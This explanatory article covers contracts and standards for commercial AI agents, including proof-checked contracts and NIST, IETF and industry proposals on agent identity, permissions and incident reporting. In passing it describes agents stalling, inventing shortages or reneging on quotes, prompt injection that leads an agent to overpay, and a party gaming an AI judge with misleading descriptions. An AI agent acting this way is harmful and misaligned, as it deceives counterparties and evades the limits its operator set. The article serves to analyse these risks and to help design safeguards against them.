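### Bargaining in good faith

To guarantee its promise to hold the paper at 85, the wholesaler could give the Airlock a signed order at that price. The Airlock would release the order if the shop paid before noon, even if the wholesaler's agent tried to withdraw it at eleven. But the guarantee wouldn't cover what the warehouse sent.

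A promise to bargain in good faith is much harder to state. The companies could require each agent to answer within a minute, honor its offers until they expire and never claim to be out of stock when its records show otherwise. An agent could stall without breaking any of these rules by making tiny concessions until the shop ran out of paper. Whether it was stalling or bargaining hard depends partly on its reasons, which the Airlock never examines.

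Some promises concern what an agent would have done in other circumstances. For example, the wholesaler might promise that its price doesn't depend on whether the shop has another supplier. The limits in the travel contract apply to the current situation and, if the parties record it, to what happened earlier. The parties can't use such limits to directly compare this morning's price with the one the agent would have quoted if the other wholesaler had still had stock.

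The parties can leave such questions to an agreed expert, as the family did with the hotel ratings. The expert can be a person or a model with a fixed prompt, and its answer counts as the truth under the contract. But the agency might write a description that wins a high rating from the model for a hotel that disappoints the family. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on misleading examples and limiting how often an agent can consult it. A court can consider vague promises with more care, so companies will probably want a legal contract for the terms they can't formalise.

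### What it costs

Nobody has yet measured the overhead of proof-carrying contracts in practice. Ciliberto and colleagues have published code and checked proofs but leave the practical evaluation to later work. They want that evaluation to report completed tasks as well as refusals, because a system that rejected everything would be perfectly safe but useless.

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Lean can handle routine arithmetic automatically, so an agent should have little trouble proving that a 900-euro booking fits a 2,000-euro budget. Harder proofs might need a separate AI prover, and no method can prove or disprove every statement a contract might contain. A proof can also arrive too late, because each one is valid for only a limited number of the Airlock's steps.

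Describing the tools and writing the contract may cost more than the proofs. Someone has to work out every effect that a booking or payment service could have, including partial failures and late charges. Companies could reuse those descriptions, much as they reuse standard contract terms today. The print shop is unlikely to do this work for one case of paper, but a wholesaler that sells to thousands of shops on the same terms could spread the cost across them.

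The published design also covers only one acting agent under one contract. In a sale between two companies, both agents may need to act and both may want to cheat. Ciliberto and colleagues leave resource sharing and subcontracting between agents to a second paper.

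## What are standards bodies proposing?

The family in the travel example dealt with one agency, so the two sides could write their own contract. A paper wholesaler with thousands of customers can't negotiate separate rules with each one. Common rules would spare everyone the effort, and public bodies and industry groups have begun to write some.

As of December 2026, most proposals from standards bodies dealt with agents' identity and permissions. Nearly all the proposals were voluntary or still in draft. They contained very little about how an agent should treat the other agent in a deal.

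### Laws, standards, drafts and specifications

People use the word "standard" for documents that bind companies to very different degrees. A law binds a company whether or not it agrees. A formal standard is a text that a recognised standards body has approved, and companies usually follow it by choice, often because their software won't connect otherwise. A draft is a proposal that can still change or be dropped. An industry specification, such as A2A, can be finished and widely used without any government's approval.

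The binding rules for agents are mostly general. Contract law applies when the wholesaler's agent breaks a promise, and competition law applies when two wholesalers' agents agree on a price. The EU's newer AI Act deals with AI directly and, among other things, requires providers to make sure people know when they're dealing with an AI system. But this duty is owed to people, so it doesn't require the wholesaler's agent to identify itself to the print shop's agent.

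The United Nations' model law on automated contracting comes closer to a set of public rules for deals between machines, though it binds nobody until a country adopts it. The Singapore government's voluntary framework for agentic AI, from January 2026, advises companies that deploy agents to limit what the agents can do and have a person approve important steps.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

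The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency for measurement and technical standards. It writes guidelines but doesn't regulate companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme for agents on 17 February 2026, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out three pillars:

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for industry to build on. It also wants the United States to lead in international standards bodies.
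- **Open protocols.** NIST looks for whatever stops agents' protocols from working together, while the National Science Foundation pays for work on open-source protocols and their security.
- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity and develops security evaluations, partly so that customers can compare products.

The evaluations could help the print shop because it could use them without the wholesaler's cooperation. But they test security, so they are more likely to show whether an agent resists prompt injection than whether it honours its quotes.

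A month before the launch, NIST had asked the public for information about agent security. According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the request focused on risks that arise when a model's output controls other software. An attacker might plant instructions in what the agent reads, or corrupt its model's training data. A model might also do harm without an attacker, by meeting its stated goal in a way nobody wanted or by pursuing the wrong goal. NIST asked how to measure an agent's security and how to limit and monitor its access. It said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines.

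In one reply, a community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), the body that developed the OpenID Connect login standard, described a mismatch between expectations and what companies had installed. Both people and agents expect very detailed control from identity systems that are still maturing.

According to outside accounts, NIST planned to publish an "interoperability profile" for agents in late 2026. Neither the initiative's page nor its launch notice, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, mentions a profile, though the notice refers more generally to "research, guidelines, and further deliverables." NIST may have added the plan later, but it is too uncertain for a company to build its schedule around.

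### A concept paper that leaves out strangers' agents

NIST published its most detailed proposal on identity 12 days before the launch. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project at NIST's cybersecurity centre. Engineers there would build a working example from commercial products and publish a guide to it.

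The paper is mostly questions. What information does an agent's identity need to include? How should a company issue and cancel an agent's keys? How can an agent prove that it has authority for a particular action? How can a company limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need? It also raises questions about keeping tamper-proof records and limiting the damage after a prompt injection.

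Booth and colleagues want to build on existing standards. They list MCP, OAuth and OpenID Connect, along with three that come from the management of large computer systems:

| Standard | What it does | Possible use for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Issues cryptographic identities to running software | The wholesaler's server can tell its sales agent from its stock program |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and revokes identities across systems | The wholesaler can retire an agent everywhere at once |
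| Next Generation Access Control | Decides access from the attributes of users and data | The agent can read paper prices but not staff records |

The list includes MCP but not A2A. This fits the paper's scope, since the project would focus on agents inside a company, where the company can control and monitor them more closely. Its three possible uses are security analysis, software development, and everyday staff work such as managing calendars. Booth and colleagues say the first effort won't address "external agents from untrusted sources", though later ones could cover public-facing agents.

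So the wholesaler could use the finished guide to manage its own sales agent. It would get less help with a message from an unknown print shop's agent. (A regular customer might count as a trusted source, but one that found the wholesaler through a registry that morning would not.)

Starting inside one company makes sense, since most companies haven't solved the problem even there. But some of the solutions depend on one company being in charge. If the wholesaler retires an agent, it can immediately cut off the agent's access to its own systems, but the shop may keep accepting the agent's messages until someone tells it to stop.

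### From shared passwords to narrow permissions

NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future*, which draws on comments on the concept paper, describes how companies get agents' identities wrong. People share their passwords with agents, use access keys that never expire, grant far more access than a task needs, and run agents under their own accounts on their own computers. If the shop's owner gives her agent her password, the wholesaler can't tell whether she or the agent placed an order.

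The post also warns against relying too much on human approval. A person who gets constant requests may start clicking "allow" without reading them, and those approvals prove very little. One remedy is to have the person approve a plan for the whole task instead of each step.

For most of the other problems, NIST points to extensions of OAuth. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes a stolen token useless by itself, because the caller must also show that it holds a private key. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, replaces a broad permission such as "create orders" with a detailed one. Here is an invented request for the paper sale:

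```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "paper_order",
      "actions": ["buy"],
      "product": "white 80 gram A4",
      "quantity": 1,
      "max_price": 100
    }
  ]
}
```

This is much narrower than an ordinary login, but it would be a poor choice for bargaining because the wholesaler's system would have to read the limit of 100 to enforce it. AP2 normally hides that limit from the seller.

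A third specification, Transaction Tokens, would carry the details of a permission along a chain of agents and narrow the permission at each step.

NIST considers consumers' agents harder to manage because a business has little or no control over how those agents identify themselves. The FIDO Alliance, which also oversees AP2, is working on ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user, but NIST describes this work as "still in early phases". NIST also says in the post that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is the easy one. In October, Booth and three co-authors continued the series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

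### Two drafts called AAuth

OAuth comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, but it becomes a standard only if it passes a long review, and many drafts don't.

Agents were a recurring subject when the IETF met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, a consultant's guide to the proposals, begins by complaining that two of them are called AAuth. Dick Hardt's AAuth is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's is a different design that would extend OAuth. A third proposal, the AI Identity Management System, belongs to WIMSE, the IETF's working group on the identity of running software.

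A company that announced "support for AAuth" would therefore need to say which one it meant. A2A's users already face a similar ambiguity between versions 0.3 and 1.0, although they can tell those apart by version number.

The IETF's participants also have to decide what an agent's identity should refer to. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports a discussion about the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. Suppose the wholesaler runs 50 copies of its sales agent. The shop may need to know only that the wholesaler takes responsibility for a message, but an investigator looking into a wrong price would want to know which copy sent it.

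Flanagan worries that identifying agents will make it easier to track the people they work for. An agent's instructions can reveal more about a person than their browsing history does. In her example, someone asks for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. She points out that a service can sometimes check an agent's authority without learning who gave it.

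The same concern applies to businesses. The instructions that explain a shop's purchase may include the information a seller would most like to have, such as the shop's spending limit, its deadline and the news that its other supplier has run out of stock.

The IETF held an exploratory session on a possible new group called AUDIT, short for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. The agenda limited discussion to use cases, scope and a draft charter, and excluded presentations of draft solutions. It listed privacy as a topic and separated logging from auditing. That difference matters to rivals. If a shop's agent trades with a wholesaler's agent, a log that only the wholesaler holds is weak evidence for the shop unless the shop can check that nobody has edited it. The agenda also listed the IETF's existing work on remote attestation as related.

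The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has its own AI projects. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), Flanagan compares them with the IETF's and finds less duplication than people might expect. She adds that ISO, IEEE, OASIS and the International Telecommunication Union's standards arm are working on other parts of the subject. Industry groups also publish guidance, such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

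### When does misconduct count as an incident?

In the autumn, US agencies turned to what companies should do after an agent goes wrong. By then federal documents had begun to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI", and NIST's centre appeared under a matching new name. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA is responsible for civilian cybersecurity. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

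For a counterparty, the definition of an incident matters more than the list. A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Three versions of a bad paper sale show what this leaves out:

| What happened | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| The wholesaler's agent invents a shortage, against its orders, to get a higher price | Yes, if the action is significant |
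| The wholesaler orders its agent to invent the shortage | No, because the operator directed it |
| A prompt injection makes the shop's agent pay 99 | No, because an attacker directed it |

The definition suits a lab worried about losing control of its own agent, but not a print shop, which loses the same money in all three cases. Other rules, such as fraud law and ordinary cybersecurity reporting, may cover the second and third cases.

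NIST also held a workshop on incidents in May, with more than 400 participants. It covered a wider range of harm, including attacks, misuse and malfunction. NIST's November report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists information sharing among the areas that need more work, along with the division of responsibility between model developers, deployers and users. If a builder finds that a model update has made its agent misquote prices, it is still unclear who should tell the customers' counterparties.

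A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them. It would help companies compare reports by giving them common names for what went wrong.

### How the proposals compare

Very little of this work had become a formal standard by early December:

| Document | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | In force, with duties that start in stages |
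| UN model law on automated contracting | Model for national laws | Finished in 2024 |
| OAuth 2.0 | Formal standard | Published in 2012 |
| NIST's concept paper on identity | Draft | Comments closed on 2 April |
| NIST's classification of attacks | Draft | Open for comments until 18 December |
| US incident practices | Voluntary guidance | Version 1.0, October |
| AI Identity Management System | Draft | With the IETF's WIMSE group |
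| The two AAuth proposals | Drafts | One is an input at the OpenID Foundation, the other would extend OAuth |
| Coalition for Secure AI's guidance | Industry guidance | Version 1.0, March |
| A2A and AP2 | Industry specifications | Versions 1.0.1 and 0.2 |

The next table compares the main topics of the technical proposals. A dash means that a subject isn't among them.

| Subject | NIST's concept paper | NIST's security request | US incident practices | IETF work | A2A and AP2 |
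|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agents' identities and keys | – | – | Identity of running software | Signed cards and logins |
| Authority | Limited and delegated permissions | Limits on access | Controls set by the operator | OAuth permissions | Payment mandates |
| Message security | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | – | Proof that a caller holds its key | Encrypted connections and signed orders |
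| Logging | Tamper-proof records | Monitoring of access | Collecting and keeping evidence | Traceable delegation (proposed) | Signed payment receipts |
| Incident reporting | – | – | To affected parties, government and the public | – | – |
| Testing | A laboratory demonstration | Ways to measure security | Checks on monitoring systems | – | – |
| Conduct in negotiation | – | – | – | – | – |

### Is conduct really left out?

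The last row slightly understates what the proposals cover. NIST's request for information covers models that pursue the wrong goals, which is a matter of behaviour. The concept paper asks how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and how a company could record it. AP2 stops an agent from paying more than its mandate allows, which limits one kind of bad bargain.

But these proposals treat behaviour mainly as a risk to the company that runs the agent. The wholesaler's agent can promise to hold 85 until noon, then ask for 99, and still pass every check. Its identity is genuine, it has authority to quote any price from 60 up, nobody has altered its messages, and the log is accurate. If the wholesaler told it to act this way, there has been no control incident either.

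The shop could later use the log to show both quotes to an arbitrator. Standards for identity and records can therefore make ordinary contract law easier to apply. They would not help the shop if the agent had made no promise and charged more to buyers with no alternative.

None of the technical proposals in the table would have a company show what its agent would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. The concept paper comes nearest when it acknowledges that an agent's actions may be hard to predict at deployment, but it deals with how to set the agent's permissions. A record of intent wouldn't fill the gap, since the pricing experiments showed that a model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what it does.

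Reyzelman (2026) writes in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer will identify visitors but won't show whether to let them in. A reader commenting on NIST's August post similarly objected that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

Standards bodies have understandably not defined fair bargaining, since doing so would mean settling a commercial and political question. Engineers in any country can agree on whether a signature is valid, but they would not agree so easily on whether a seller may charge more to a customer who has nowhere else to go, as human sellers routinely do. A standards body could more easily define an offer, an acceptance and an expiry time, and then test whether agents respect them. Small experiments with formal bargaining rules suggest that this is practical.

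Testing would have to develop alongside any such rules. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt Labs told SiliconANGLE (*NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026) that standards alone won't prevent abuse, and that companies also need to see how their agents behave under attack. Cobalt sells that kind of testing, but he is right, because the injection experiments found weaknesses that paperwork would not have revealed.

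### Too early or too late?

NIST argues that without common rules, companies may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". The National Law Review adds that if every vendor builds its own design, agents won't be able to communicate, and it will be hard to trace who is liable or to audit what happened. The two AAuths and the competing payment schemes suggest that fragmentation has already started.

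One reason to wait before setting a formal standard is that the designs are still changing. A2A went from announcement to its first stable version in 11 months, and much of its format changed in that time. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to the risks of AI, took about two years. A formal standard that took as long could describe agents that nobody uses any more. It might also never catch on, as happened with the FIPA language.

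The arguments for setting standards early and for waiting are both sound, but they apply to different parts of the problem. Keys, signatures and limited permissions have changed slowly. OAuth 2.0 is 14 years old, and MCP still relies on the OAuth framework to authorise agents. Agreeing early on how an agent proves who it works for therefore carries little risk. Fixing how agents should bargain is riskier, because researchers are still finding out what happens when they do.

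Some people worry more about who writes the rules than about when they are written. NIST calls its initiative "industry-led", which the National Law Review takes to mean that NIST will coordinate companies instead of giving them orders. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises institutions that taking part early may let them help shape standards before those standards affect government purchasing and supervision. This is good advice for a bank, which can afford to send someone, but a print shop can't, even though a voluntary standard may still end up in its suppliers' contracts.

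Smaller vendors are trying to influence the result as well. At least three readers who commented on NIST's August post recommended systems that they or their companies had built. None of this proves that any vendor has shaped a standard to favour itself, but the risk is real. A large company could push for a design that makes its own login service the easiest choice, or resist a rule that every agent must disclose which model it runs on.

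National interests raise a similar problem. NIST's launch notice lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among the initiative's aims. A Chinese phone maker or a European wholesaler could reasonably ask whether rules written with that aim will suit it. But agents from different countries will need common rules as much as agents from different companies do.
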